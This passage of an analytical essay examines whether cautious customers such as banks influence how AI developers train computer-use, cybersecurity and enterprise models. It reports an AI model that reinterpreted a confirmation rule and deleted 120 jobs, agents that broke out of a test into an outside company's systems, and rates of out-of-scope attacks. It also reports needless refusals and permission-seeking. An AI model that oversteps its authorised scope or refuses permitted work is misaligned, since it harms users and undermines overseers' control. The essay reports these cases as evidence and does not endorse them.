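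Customers can also disagree about whether a behaviour is desirable. When OpenAI tested how well it could monitor GPT-5.6, it treated needless requests for permission as a way of avoiding the task. The software firm would agree, but a cautious bank might welcome the extra question. One set of weights can have only one default, unless the developer trains the model to vary its behaviour with the customer's instructions. OpenAI attempts this with customisable confirmation policies.

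The decoupling side has two good answers. The first is that the damage is usually temporary. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* notes that Altman presented the decline in writing as a trade-off over resources, not a permanent direction. He hoped later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5, the older model he compared it to. That would restore writing quality without removing coding ability. The second answer is that the complaint had nothing to do with caution. An advertising agency that lets its model act freely has the same complaint about bad prose as a bank that forbids its model to act at all.

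I find no caution-specific veto in this case.

### Buyers who leave or wait

A bank's security team can check that a database account is read-only, but it cannot inspect a model's billions of weights to confirm that the model will always follow an instruction. The team has some reason to doubt that it will. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 received a reminder that any deletion needed the user's explicit confirmation in the current turn. The model quoted the reminder in its reasoning, decided that an earlier request to "clean up the batch" counted as confirmation, and deleted 120 jobs.

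A bank that merely dislikes a capability can switch it off and keep paying. If it leaves, the developer loses all of the bank's payments, including those for reading loan files. The bank's *v* in the developer's sum then falls from zero to minus everything the developer earned from that bank after serving costs.

Suppose that, in the invented example, banks worth $0.3 billion withdraw because they don't trust the switch. The total falls from $1.2 billion to $0.9 billion, below the $1.0 billion training cost, so the capability is not worth training, just as if there were no switch.

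Delay can cost the laboratory just as much. If banks would have paid $0.9 billion, spread evenly over a model's 18-month life, but spend the first six months testing it before buying, the laboratory also loses $0.3 billion.

The laboratory has a cheaper remedy than giving up the capability. It could spend $0.1 billion on better controls, such as narrower permissions, records that a bank's auditors can inspect, and more training in obedience. If these win back $0.25 billion of the banks' business, the total is

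0.9 + 0.25 − 0.1 = $1.05 billion,

and the laboratory trains the capability after all. It gains $0.05 billion, compared with $0.2 billion when the banks trusted the switch. Their caution has cost the laboratory $0.15 billion and changed the product, but the model still learns to work unsupervised.

This is the usual outcome to expect, because most of what a cautious buyer fears is an accident in its own systems, and controls can make such accidents rarer. Caution becomes a veto only when controls cannot repair enough of the loss. Let *G* be what the laboratory would gain from the capability if nobody left, *L* the earnings it loses when buyers leave, *R* the part of those earnings that controls win back, and *K* the cost of the controls. The laboratory drops the capability when

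*L* > *G* and *L* − *R* + *K* > *G*.

For the banks to have a veto, their departures must cost more than the capability would gain, even after the laboratory has tried the best controls it can afford. In the example *G* is $0.2 billion, so controls that cost $0.1 billion must recover more than $0.2 billion to prevent a veto. If they recovered only $0.15 billion, the total would be $0.95 billion and the banks would still have their veto.

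A defender of decoupling will say that these conditions rarely all hold at once, and there are good reasons to agree. The example holds only by a thin margin. If software firms would pay $2.0 billion for the capability instead of $0.9 billion, *G* would be $1.3 billion, and the laboratory could train it even if it lost all of these banks. The capabilities that demanding customers value most are therefore the hardest for cautious buyers to block.

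Banks also need a suitable model to switch to. If every leading developer trains the same capability, a bank that leaves has to use an older or weaker model, or do without. A single bank also has little influence. If the $0.3 billion came from thirty banks of equal size, the departure of one would lower the total from $1.2 billion to $1.19 billion. The banks would have to leave together, which is more likely if a regulator or an insurer sets the same condition for all of them.

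The veto is most plausible when buyers object to the capability's existence, not just to its use in their own systems. A bank might refuse to fund a model that can break into computer networks because criminals could turn another customer's copy against it. Stricter permissions on the bank's own copy would not prevent that, so *R* would be close to zero. The outcome would then depend on whether such buyers were worth more to the developer than the capability.

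## Computer-use models that were separate and then merged

Decoupling predicts that separate variants will merge back into the shared model. For a while, computer use looked like an exception. OpenAI launched a separate model for it in January 2025 and Google did the same that October, while both kept serving other customers with their general models. By the summer of 2026, both companies had moved computer use into their general models. For cautious buyers, it matters why the separate models existed and what those buyers got when the models disappeared.

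### How a model operates a computer

Suppose the bank keeps its customers' addresses in an old records program that other software can reach only through the screen, and a clerk asks the model to change one address. In the usual cycle, the model receives a screenshot, proposes an action and receives a new screenshot. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for software developers, describes a version in which the model's first output is often a request for a screenshot. In this version, the model can also return several actions at once, such as clicking a point on the screen, typing an account number and pressing Enter.

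Aiming is hard for a model because it has to give each click as a pair of coordinates. If the bank's software shrinks a screen of 2,880 by 1,800 pixels to 1,440 by 900 before sending it, and the model proposes a click at (700, 410), the software has to double both numbers and click at (1400, 820). A button 20 pixels high on the real screen is only 10 pixels high in the smaller picture, so a click six pixels above its centre in that picture misses. The same six-pixel error in a full-size picture would still hit the button. OpenAI therefore recommends sending screenshots at full resolution, up to 10.24 million pixels.

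Mistakes also accumulate. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and never recovers from an error, it finishes a 50-step task 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). At 99% per step, it finishes 61% of the time. A model that notices and undoes wrong clicks can finish much more often, so developers train for recovery as well as accuracy.

OpenAI also trained GPT-5.4 to write short scripts that operate a web page directly, which suits repetitive jobs such as checking the same field on 200 records.

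### The extra training

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes teaching Claude to count pixels so it could tell how far to move the cursor. Anthropic trained it on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and kept it off the internet for safety. The company was surprised by how quickly Claude applied the skill to other software.

OpenAI trained its separate model in two stages, according to its *Operator System Card* (2025). Supervised learning, which included demonstrations by people solving tasks on a computer, taught the model to read a screen and click accurately. Reinforcement learning then taught it to reason through a task, correct errors and adapt to unexpected events.

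Both companies started from a model that could already interpret images, and better vision helps with much more than computer use. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.4's gains in computer use partly to better general vision, which also cut its average error on a document-reading test from 0.140 to 0.109. A bank that only wants its loan files read accurately benefits from that training too. This overlap gives a developer a reason to combine the skills in one model, whether or not cautious buyers can switch one of them off.

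### Three routes into the general model

Anthropic never sold computer use separately. On October 22, 2024, it released an upgraded version of its general model Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer, at the same price and speed as the previous version. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) explains that the company wanted to teach general computer skills instead of making a specific tool for each task. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary tasks on a desktop computer, Claude scored only 14.9% from screenshots alone, or 22.0% when it could take more steps, compared with about 72% for people.

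Three months later, OpenAI instead introduced a separate model for computer use. *Computer-Using Agent* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the model, which combined the vision of GPT-4o, then the company's general model, with further reinforcement learning. It scored 38.1% on OSWorld. OpenAI first offered it through Operator, a web-browsing product for US subscribers to its most expensive individual plan. In May, OpenAI rebuilt Operator on its newer o3 model but left the version for software developers on GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2025).

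When OpenAI launched Operator, the Australian publication Information Age reported that the company planned to make it part of ChatGPT eventually. This did not require merging the models, since ChatGPT could have used a separate one for computer use. OpenAI merged the models on March 5, 2026, when it released GPT-5.4, its first general-purpose model with "native" computer use. *Deprecation notice*, a forum post relaying an email from OpenAI, gives July 23, 2026 as the separate model's shutdown date, exactly eighteen months after the Operator launch.

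Google's separate model lasted an even shorter time. Google announced it on October 7, 2025, in *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025), as a specialised model built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had optimised it mainly for web browsers and not yet for controlling a desktop.

Google's pages conflict on when the merger happened. Quiros (2026), in *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, wrote on June 24 that computer use had previously been available only in the separate 2.5 model. But *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model*, a Google documentation page last updated on April 28, already said that Gemini 3 Pro and Flash had it built in. Google released previews of those two models in November and December 2025, according to its *Gemini deprecations* page. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* also lists an OSWorld score of 65.1 for Gemini 3 Flash,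 which suggests that this model could operate a computer.

The documentation is more convincing, since a company has good reason to present a feature as new in a launch post. If the documentation is right, Google's general models could operate computers less than seven months after the separate model appeared. The June release then seems to have turned that skill into a finished product rather than added it to a shared model for the first time.

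### What merging gained and cost

OpenAI published GPT-5.4's scores alongside those of GPT-5.2, its previous general reasoning model, and GPT-5.3-Codex, a variant for programming. It had built both the Codex model's programming skills and computer use into GPT-5.4, so these scores reflect two mergers.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a desktop computer | 75.0% | 74.0% | 47.3% |
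| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work through typed commands | 75.1% | 77.3% | 62.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Solve software engineering problems | 57.7% | 56.8% | 55.6% |
| GDPval | Produce professional work in 44 occupations | 83.0% | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure information online | 82.7% | 77.3% | 65.8% |

GPT-5.4 scored 27.7 percentage points higher than GPT-5.2 at operating a computer, but only one point higher than the Codex model. Most of this improvement was therefore already in a variant that OpenAI sold to programmers, and GPT-5.4 made it available to everyone else.

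Some of the improvement may not come from training. OpenAI had earlier reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% on OSWorld-Verified. With the same weights, it scored 74.0% once a new setting let it receive screenshots at their original resolution. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.2 was also tested with this setting, so the gap between the two general models may be partly due to screenshot resolution.

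The visible loss is 2.2 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the programming variant stayed ahead of GPT-5.4. This small gap is hard to blame on computer use because the two models differ in much else. To isolate the effect, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without computer use and compare the two versions on other tasks, and it has not published such a test. The bank therefore can't tell whether computer use made GPT-5.4 slightly worse at reading loan files than it might have been, although the model did improve on most of the office work OpenAI measured.

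OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compares how carefully GPT-5.4, the merged model, and the Codex variant treat a user's files. On avoiding accidental destructive actions, GPT-5.4 scored 0.86 and the Codex model 0.88, which OpenAI regards as about equal. A harder test asked the models to undo their own changes after a long session without disturbing the user's work. GPT-5.4 preserved the user's work 53% of the time, compared with 8% for the Codex model. OpenAI had trained specifically for this.

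None of these comparisons include the separate computer-use model. The closest evidence is a testimonial from a customer that used GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 property-tax and homeowners' association websites. The customer reported that GPT-5.4 succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time, compared with roughly 73% to 79% for earlier computer-use models. The customer also reported that sessions ran about three times as fast and used about 70% fewer tokens. OpenAI chose the quotation for its launch announcement, and the customer did not name the earlier models or describe how it ran the comparison, so the testimonial is weak evidence about the size of the gain, though the direction fits the other results.

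The separate model was also slow and could take in little at once. Its page in OpenAI's model catalogue, *computer-use-preview*, lists its speed as "slow" and its context window, the most text and images it could take into account at once, as 8,192 tokens. A 50,000-token loan file would not fit, so the bank would have needed one model to read the file and another to enter the figures in its records program. GPT-5.4 can do both, with a window of up to a million tokens.

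Prices favoured the merged model as well. The separate model cost $3 per million tokens read and $12 per million written, against $2.50 and $15 for GPT-5.4. Computer use involves far more reading than writing, because the model reads a new screenshot at every step. A session that read a million tokens and wrote 20,000 would have cost $3.24 on the old model and $2.80 on the new one. If GPT-5.4 really used 70% fewer tokens, its cost would fall to $0.84. A customer would need a strong reason to keep paying for the separate model at those prices, and a dislike of autonomous action would not be one, because that model was only for autonomous action.

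### What cautious buyers received

OpenAI had trained much of the separate model's caution into its weights. The model asked for confirmation before sending an email or placing an order, and it declined all banking transactions. This policy was the same for every customer. A bank could instruct the model to ask for confirmation more often, but OpenAI had not trained the model to treat such instructions as the governing policy.

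For GPT-5.4, OpenAI stopped training a single confirmation policy into the model, according to the system card. It instead trained the model to follow two written policies, one from OpenAI for high-risk actions and one that the customer's software developers can write. The bank might require approval before the model saves any change to a customer's record, while a firm that tests websites on dummy data might require almost none.

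OpenAI's guide suggests three levels of control for customers who write their own policy:

- The user takes over completely for the final step of changing a password or for getting past a browser's security warning.
- The model asks immediately before it deletes data, sends a message on someone's behalf or confirms a financial transaction.
- The model can go ahead without asking again if the user's original request clearly allowed it, for example when uploading a file or logging in to a site the user named.

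The guide also says the model should do all the safe work first and stop to ask just before the risky step. For the clerk's address change, it would find the record, fill in the new address and ask before pressing "Save".

This change in how OpenAI trained its shared model serves customers who want tighter limits, so it is some evidence that caution can add a training target. The evidence is limited because OpenAI does not attribute the change to demand from cautious customers. The first benefit OpenAI lists is that it can revise its own policy quickly when something goes wrong. The same training also lets a bold customer loosen the policy. Measured performance barely changed. On general confirmations, GPT-5.4 scored 0.94, the same as GPT-5.2 and slightly above the Codex model's 0.91. OpenAI gave no separate score for policies written by customers, which a bank would most want to see.

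In September 2026 OpenAI added another control outside the model's weights. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, customers that run agents in a browser hosted by OpenAI can have their own software approve the websites the agent visits and handle sign-ins.

Google offered two optional safeguards with Gemini 3.5 Flash. One requires the user to confirm sensitive or irreversible actions. The other stops a task automatically if the system detects an indirect prompt injection, which is a command hidden in a web page or document. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* reports that both are off by default. This suits customers that want speed, but a bank that wants the safeguards has to know about them and turn them on.

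Customers can relax some of Google's other protections. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation, records a setting that lets customers list the safety policies they want disabled. Google added a warning that confirmation requests may continue even then, so the customer's software must be able to handle them.

Google did change the weights in one way. Quiros reports that it used "targeted adversarial training", in which developers expose a model to attacks during training so that it learns to resist them. Every customer gets the resulting model, including those that leave both safeguards off. The Next Web notes that Google published no research or test results showing how well the training works. As with training in obedience, bold customers want this training at least as much as cautious ones do.

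Both developers thus responded to caution mostly by adding controls, as the decoupling argument predicts. Meanwhile, they kept training for autonomous computer use. OpenAI's confirmation policies also required new training.

### Why the models were separate at first

The developer might have kept computer use in a separate model to contain the risk until it understood the skill. If so, caution did shape early training, but it was the developer's caution rather than its buyers'.

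Operator's launch gives this reading some support. OpenAI released it to a limited group so it could monitor real use closely. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI had tested the model on 100 tasks like those it expected from users and found 13 harmful mistakes. Eight were easy to reverse, but the other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

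OpenAI also made the model unusually quick to refuse. On a standard test, Operator's model avoided needless refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. If OpenAI had trained that caution into GPT-4o instead of a model with separate weights, customers who only wanted to chat would also have met more needless refusals. This is the best evidence that OpenAI kept the model separate partly to contain such side effects.

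Containment doesn't explain the rest of the history very well. OpenAI rated the separate model's added risk of helping to make biological weapons or of acting independently as low, no higher than GPT-4o's. Its general models could also use computers to some extent before March 2026, since GPT-5.2 could already complete 47.3% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified. When OpenAI did announce native computer use in a general model, it chose the first one it treated as having high cyber capability. If containment had been its main purpose, OpenAI would more likely have merged the skill into a weaker model first.

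Anthropic had argued for that order. In 2024 it judged that it was better to introduce computer use while its models still needed only the second of its safety levels than to add the skill for the first time to a model that already posed serious risks. Starting early would let it deal with problems before the stakes rose. On this reasoning, safety favors putting the skill in the general model early.

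Immaturity explains more of the evidence, since an unreliable skill is easier to work on outside the main product. OpenAI's separate model succeeded in only 4 of 10 attempts at a simple text-editing task, and it struggled with screens unlike those in its training. Google's separate model did not yet handle desktops well, but the general-purpose model that succeeded it worked across browsers, phones and desktops.

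Google advertised its separate model as offering leading quality with the lowest delay of the models it compared. Speed became a weaker reason for a separate model as small general models improved. Gemini 3.5 Flash, part of Google's faster, cheaper line, scored 78.4 on OSWorld, according to The Decoder, slightly above the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.2. Cost is a less likely motive for OpenAI, whose separate model was slow and had a higher price per input token than GPT-5.4 later did.

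The most likely explanation is that OpenAI and Google kept computer use in separate models because the skill was unfinished, and that OpenAI also used the separation to be stricter. These reasons seem to have faded once general models were better at computer use. None of this depended on cautious buyers. Operator's first customers were individuals who wanted it to order their groceries, and Google's early testers wanted to automate office work and software testing.

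### The specialised models that remain

Neither OpenAI nor Google went back to a separate model after the mergers. OpenAI lists computer use among the skills of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and of GPT-6.1 Terra, a faster model from October that it also promotes for visual reasoning and writing. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list it as a built-in function of a Gemini 4 model. OpenAI will also shut down its programming variant, GPT-5.3-Codex, on April 1, 2027, and recommends the general model GPT-6 Sol in its place.

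Other companies have made specialised computer-use models, including Amazon's Nova Act and Microsoft's Fara-7B, both from 2025. Fara-7B is small enough to run on a customer's own machine, so screenshots can stay there. A bank might well value the privacy and low cost, which a switch in a large shared model can't provide, but it would still be buying a model made to act. The clearest counterexample to decoupling would be a full-price model that a developer trained to do less because cautious customers wanted it, and a computer-use model is unlikely to be one.

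Some businesses depended on the separate models. In a forum post titled *Is computer-use-preview retiring with no replacement?*, a programmer working for a corporate client on Microsoft's Azure cloud service asked whether OpenAI's model would return on its own or as part of another. The retirement date had already moved once, from January to April. OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before it retires a general model and at least three months for a specialised variant. It may give as little as two weeks for a preview, and the computer-use model was a preview. A bank that takes six months to test a model before using it could lose a specialised one before it finished testing.

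## Models built for governments, security teams and enterprises

OpenAI and Google gave up their separate computer-use models once their general models could do the same work. Other separate models exist because of who buys them. Anthropic has built models for American intelligence and defence agencies, and OpenAI has built a series for security professionals. These products suggest that a group of customers can get training targets of its own. To find out whether cautious buyers have ever done so, three questions need an answer for each product:

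1. Are its weights different from the shared model's?
2. Did a group of customers cause the difference?
3. Is the result more limited than the shared model, or more permissive?

A product is a counterexample to decoupling only if its weights differ, cautious buyers caused the difference, and the result is more limited.

### Claude Gov

Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) introduced a custom set of models that only agencies working in classified environments can use. Anthropic built them using direct feedback from its government customers. It says they refuse less when handling classified information, better understand intelligence and defence documents, know more of the languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better.

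Anthropic published neither the training method nor any test scores, but Claude Gov's weights almost certainly differ from the shared model's. Telling the shared model that its user holds a security clearance might reduce refusals, but an instruction could not teach it a dialect it barely knows. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* reports that government customers could already use two ordinary models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon's cloud. Claude Gov was therefore for customers who wanted something the general models did not provide.

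Intelligence agencies are among the world's most careful customers about who sees their data, which is different from being careful about what a model may do by itself. Isolated networks and vetted staff protect the data without any change to the model's weights. Where the agencies did influence training, they got a model that refuses fewer requests.

The Pentagon has also pressed for fewer limits than Anthropic wanted. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* reports a continuing legal battle between the two over Anthropic's usage restrictions. Poulson writes in *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude* that Anthropic had demanded assurances that the military would not use its products for mass domestic surveillance or for killing without human approval.

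In September 2026 Teresa Carlson, Anthropic's head of public sector, said that two of the company's commercial lines, Mythos and Opus, would become available in classified environments. If the agencies get the commercial weights, Claude Gov could stop being a separate model, as the computer-use models did.

### Three levels of access for security teams

Security professionals break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Their requests can look just like a criminal's, so general models often refuse them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

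OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, a version of GPT-5.4 trained further to refuse legitimate security work less often and to analyse compiled software without its source code. Only vetted customers could apply. OpenAI warned that it might limit access for customers with zero data retention, because it cannot see how they use the model. A bank's security team might therefore have to choose between using the more permissive model and following the bank's own data rules.

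By May there were three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out:

- GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, for general work.
- GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, for most defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking repairs. OpenAI's classifiers block these approved users less often.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, for a smaller group doing specialised work such as authorised penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into a system. This level is the most permissive and has the strictest checks on who is using it.

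The first two levels use the same weights with different safeguards, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber is a variant. OpenAI trained the May preview mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

The full version, released on June 22, was both more permissive and more capable. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5, so it failed about a fifth fewer tasks. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks, it scored 39.5% against 25.95%. OpenAI reported these scores for its own product, but they leave little doubt that the company did more than train the model to refuse fewer requests.

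### Why a switch was not enough

OpenAI's figures from August explain why it needed a variant at all. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue offers the shared model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that normally screen security requests. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built by training Sol further. OpenAI gave each a set of advanced security requests and measured how many it would complete:

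| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards raised the test score by half a percentage point, and further training raised it by another 93 points. OpenAI designed the test around the most sensitive requests, so the difference in everyday defensive work is surely smaller. The result still fits the prediction that surviving variants will be more permissive.

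A group of customers also helped cause the change. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber's successor differently, and says the higher completion rate addresses feedback from security researchers who kept getting refusals from the earlier model. Customers can thus influence training, at least when they want the model to do more.

Security teams are also a promising market. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm about AI-driven cyber* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI sees security as an important way to increase its sales to businesses. The research firm Gartner forecast that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would nearly double to $51.3 billion in 2026. That figure covers far more than specialised models, but it helps explain why OpenAI released four of them in a year.

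The other large developers have relied more on access tiers. Google offers vetted defenders its general model Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails, according to Shao. Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 to verified public-sector security teams on November 30 (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). How well access tiers work depends on how much of a model's reluctance is trained into its weights.

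Specialised training also has drawbacks. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports. Adding that training to the shared model could have made it worse for other customers and more permissive for everyone.

### A permissive model that stays within bounds

GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, 2026, is the hardest of these models to classify. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find exploitable vulnerabilities "while staying within the scope that researchers set". In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*, Riley (2026) connects this training to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

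OpenAI based a new test on the incident. The test gives the model a difficult assignment in an environment with other services that are deliberately easy to break into. Attacking any of them counts as a violation. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI added the instructions, it saw no violations by GPT-6 Cyber.

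The model therefore accepts more jobs but is more restrained about which systems it touches. A cautious bank would welcome this restraint because it would not want a tester's AI to move from a practice server into the payment system. But penetration testers need the restraint just as much, because they have permission to test only the systems on an agreed list. Also, in Riley's account, the immediate reason for the training was OpenAI's own accident.

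Some of the improvement may come from the underlying model. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on Sol and GPT-6 Cyber on GPT-6 Astra, the general model that followed Sol. *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* reports that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. If some of the improvement did come from Astra, customers of the general model also got some of this restraint.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. One set of weights therefore has two levels of caution, and OpenAI decides which one a user gets. OpenAI applies the stricter level to people it has reason to distrust, but the same method could presumably serve a bank that asks for a careful model. The developer would then have even less reason to train a more limited variant for the bank.

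### Plans for agencies and large companies

Claude for Government is an application for agencies with sensitive unclassified work. Anthropic's *Responsible AI that meets government needs* lists it separately from Claude Gov, a different product with a similar name. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government* says the application has the same foundation as Claude Enterprise, the plan for large companies. The difference is an isolated environment with FedRAMP High authorisation, the strictest level in the American government's security programme for cloud services.

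The release schedule is good evidence that government agencies get the same models as commercial customers. According to Anthropic's *Model availability in Claude for Government* (2026), new models typically reach Claude for Government on the day of their commercial release or within two days, depending on when Google's cloud service has them. Anthropic does not mention any further training for agencies.

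Agencies also get the tools for autonomous work. Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026) describes a desktop version with a programming agent and another that works directly with files, built on the same application that commercial customers use. Cautious agencies can rely on its controls, which let administrators restrict which models each group uses, limit its spending and control outside connections, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic wants to get Claude working across all Government arms*. Carlson said in September that some organisations were not yet ready for the full capabilities, and she had no objection to a "crawl, walk, run" approach. Agencies at an early stage of that approach use the same model as the others, with more of its capabilities switched off.

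Companies on Claude Enterprise and ChatGPT Enterprise also get the general models, as ChatGPT Enterprise customers did with GPT-5.4. Enterprise plans add central sign-in, role-based permissions, usage records and rules for how long to keep data.

Both companies also exclude business customers' conversations from training by default. This protects the bank's loan files, but it means that a clerk's corrections to an overeager model are not used to train the next one, so the bank has to complain to its account manager instead.

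OpenAI tells customers when they are buying different weights. *Daybreak Red*, a page in its model catalogue, lists the security models under their own identifier, and customers need separate approval to use them.

### Sizes, prices and Qwen's split

Developers routinely train separate models for different budgets. In late 2025 Anthropic charged $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written for its small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and $5 and $25 for its large model, Claude Opus 4.5. Summarizing a 50,000-token loan file in 1,000 tokens would cost 5.5 cents with Haiku and 27.5 cents with Opus. A bank with 100,000 such files a year would pay $5,500 or $27,500.

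These tiers sort customers by price and by how hard their work is, but not by caution, since a cheaper model may be just as good at taking actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, is just as good at computer use. A bank that buys a small model to save money still gets one that can click buttons if given the tools.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, could either answer at once or reason at length first, and users could switch between the two. In July the Qwen team announced that it would instead train separate models for instructions and for reasoning, to get the best quality from each. The change was not a response to cautious customers, and neither model was meant to be more limited.

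The split still matters to the argument about switches because Qwen's team concluded that combining the two modes in one set of weights was holding back quality, even though users could turn long reasoning off. A capability can therefore make a model worse even for customers who never use it, which is the *d* in the developer's sum. But this loss is not inevitable. A month later another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, released V3.1, a single model with both modes.

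### Suppliers to regulated firms

Cautious buyers are most likely to determine training at companies that depend on them. Cohere, a Canadian developer, sells mainly to governments and businesses, including banks. IBM sells its Granite models to many of the same kinds of customer.

Cohere designed Command A, its main model of March 2025, to run on as few as two graphics processors, so a bank can run it on its own machines without sending loan files elsewhere. But Cohere did not train the model for less autonomy, and promoted it for agents that use a company's tools. It also worked with Royal Bank of Canada on a banking version of North, its platform for such agents. The bank wanted help with automation as well as control of its data.

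Cohere has also trained its models to support "safety modes". A customer can choose a strict mode, in which the model avoids more sensitive subjects, or a contextual mode that allows more. This training suits cautious companies, although it changes only what the model will discuss and doesn't limit its ability to act. Even though Cohere supplies regulated firms, it found it more practical to train both modes into one model than to build a second.

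IBM sells its Granite models largely on their small size and legal assurances. It released Granite 4.0 in October 2025 with weights that anyone can download, digital signatures that let customers check that nobody has altered them, and certification under an international standard for managing AI. IBM offers to cover certain copyright claims when customers run Granite on its platform. It also promotes the models' ability to call tools, which agents need.

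Cautious customers may influence which data IBM uses to train its models. The company screens its training data for legal and ethical problems, which makes its promise to cover copyright claims less risky. A bank that fears being sued gives IBM a commercial reason to leave out questionable documents. This affects the model's weights, but it limits only the training data and does not stop IBM from training the model to act.

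Neither company was at the frontier in 2025. Cohere compared Command A with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, although OpenAI and Anthropic already sold stronger reasoning models. The largest Granite 4.0 model had 32 billion weights, small enough to run cheaply but far too small to match the leading general models on hard problems. Both companies' customers accepted less capability in return for control, lower costs or legal protection. The gap came from size and budget, so it isn't evidence of demand for a less autonomous model. But these models do give a bank that distrusts the large developers an alternative for simple work such as summarising loan files, which makes its threat to leave more credible.

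### Looking for a true counterexample

| Product | Different weights? | Who or what caused the difference? | More limited or more permissive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Almost certainly | National security agencies | More permissive |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access; Daybreak Blue | No | Security teams | More permissive, through safeguards |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber | Yes | Security teams | More permissive |
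| GPT-6 Cyber | Yes | Security teams and OpenAI's own incident | More permissive about tasks, more restrained about targets |
| Claude for Government | Apparently not | Agencies' security rules | More limited, through settings |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Claude Enterprise | No | Companies' need for control | More limited, through settings |
| Small and large models | Yes | Budgets and difficulty of work | Neither by design |
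| Cohere Command A | Yes | Businesses that want control of data | Neither, with a strict mode for content |
| IBM Granite | Yes | Businesses that want low cost and legal assurance | Screened data, but no less autonomy |
| Qwen's separate models | Yes | Quality | Neither |

None of the products in the table is a true counterexample. That would be a version of a leading model that the developer had trained to read and analyse but deliberately not to carry out long tasks alone, and that banks would buy at about full price after rejecting the ordinary model with its tools disabled. When developers changed a model's weights at the request of a group of customers, those customers mostly wanted fewer refusals, more skill or more control over their data. Developers gave customers who wanted less autonomy settings to limit it, rather than a model with different weights.

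A developer could have trained such a model under a private contract. Poulson quotes the Financial Times as reporting that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency, partly to "customise models for specific applications". Such customisation might mean further training, or only new instructions and tools. But if banks preferred a model for its restraint, its developer would have a strong reason to advertise it to other banks.

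## When a developer leaves a capability out of training

Caution has changed what at least one leading developer trains. In 2026 Anthropic tried to reduce the hacking skills of a general model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training of the next two, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. It sold all three to ordinary customers. This suggests that decoupling doesn't hold for every kind of caution. If it did, Anthropic would have trained the skill anyway, sold it to security teams and blocked it for everyone else, as it did that same summer with a different pair of products.

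### One model with a fallback

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Anyone could buy Fable. Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in a programme called Project Glasswing.

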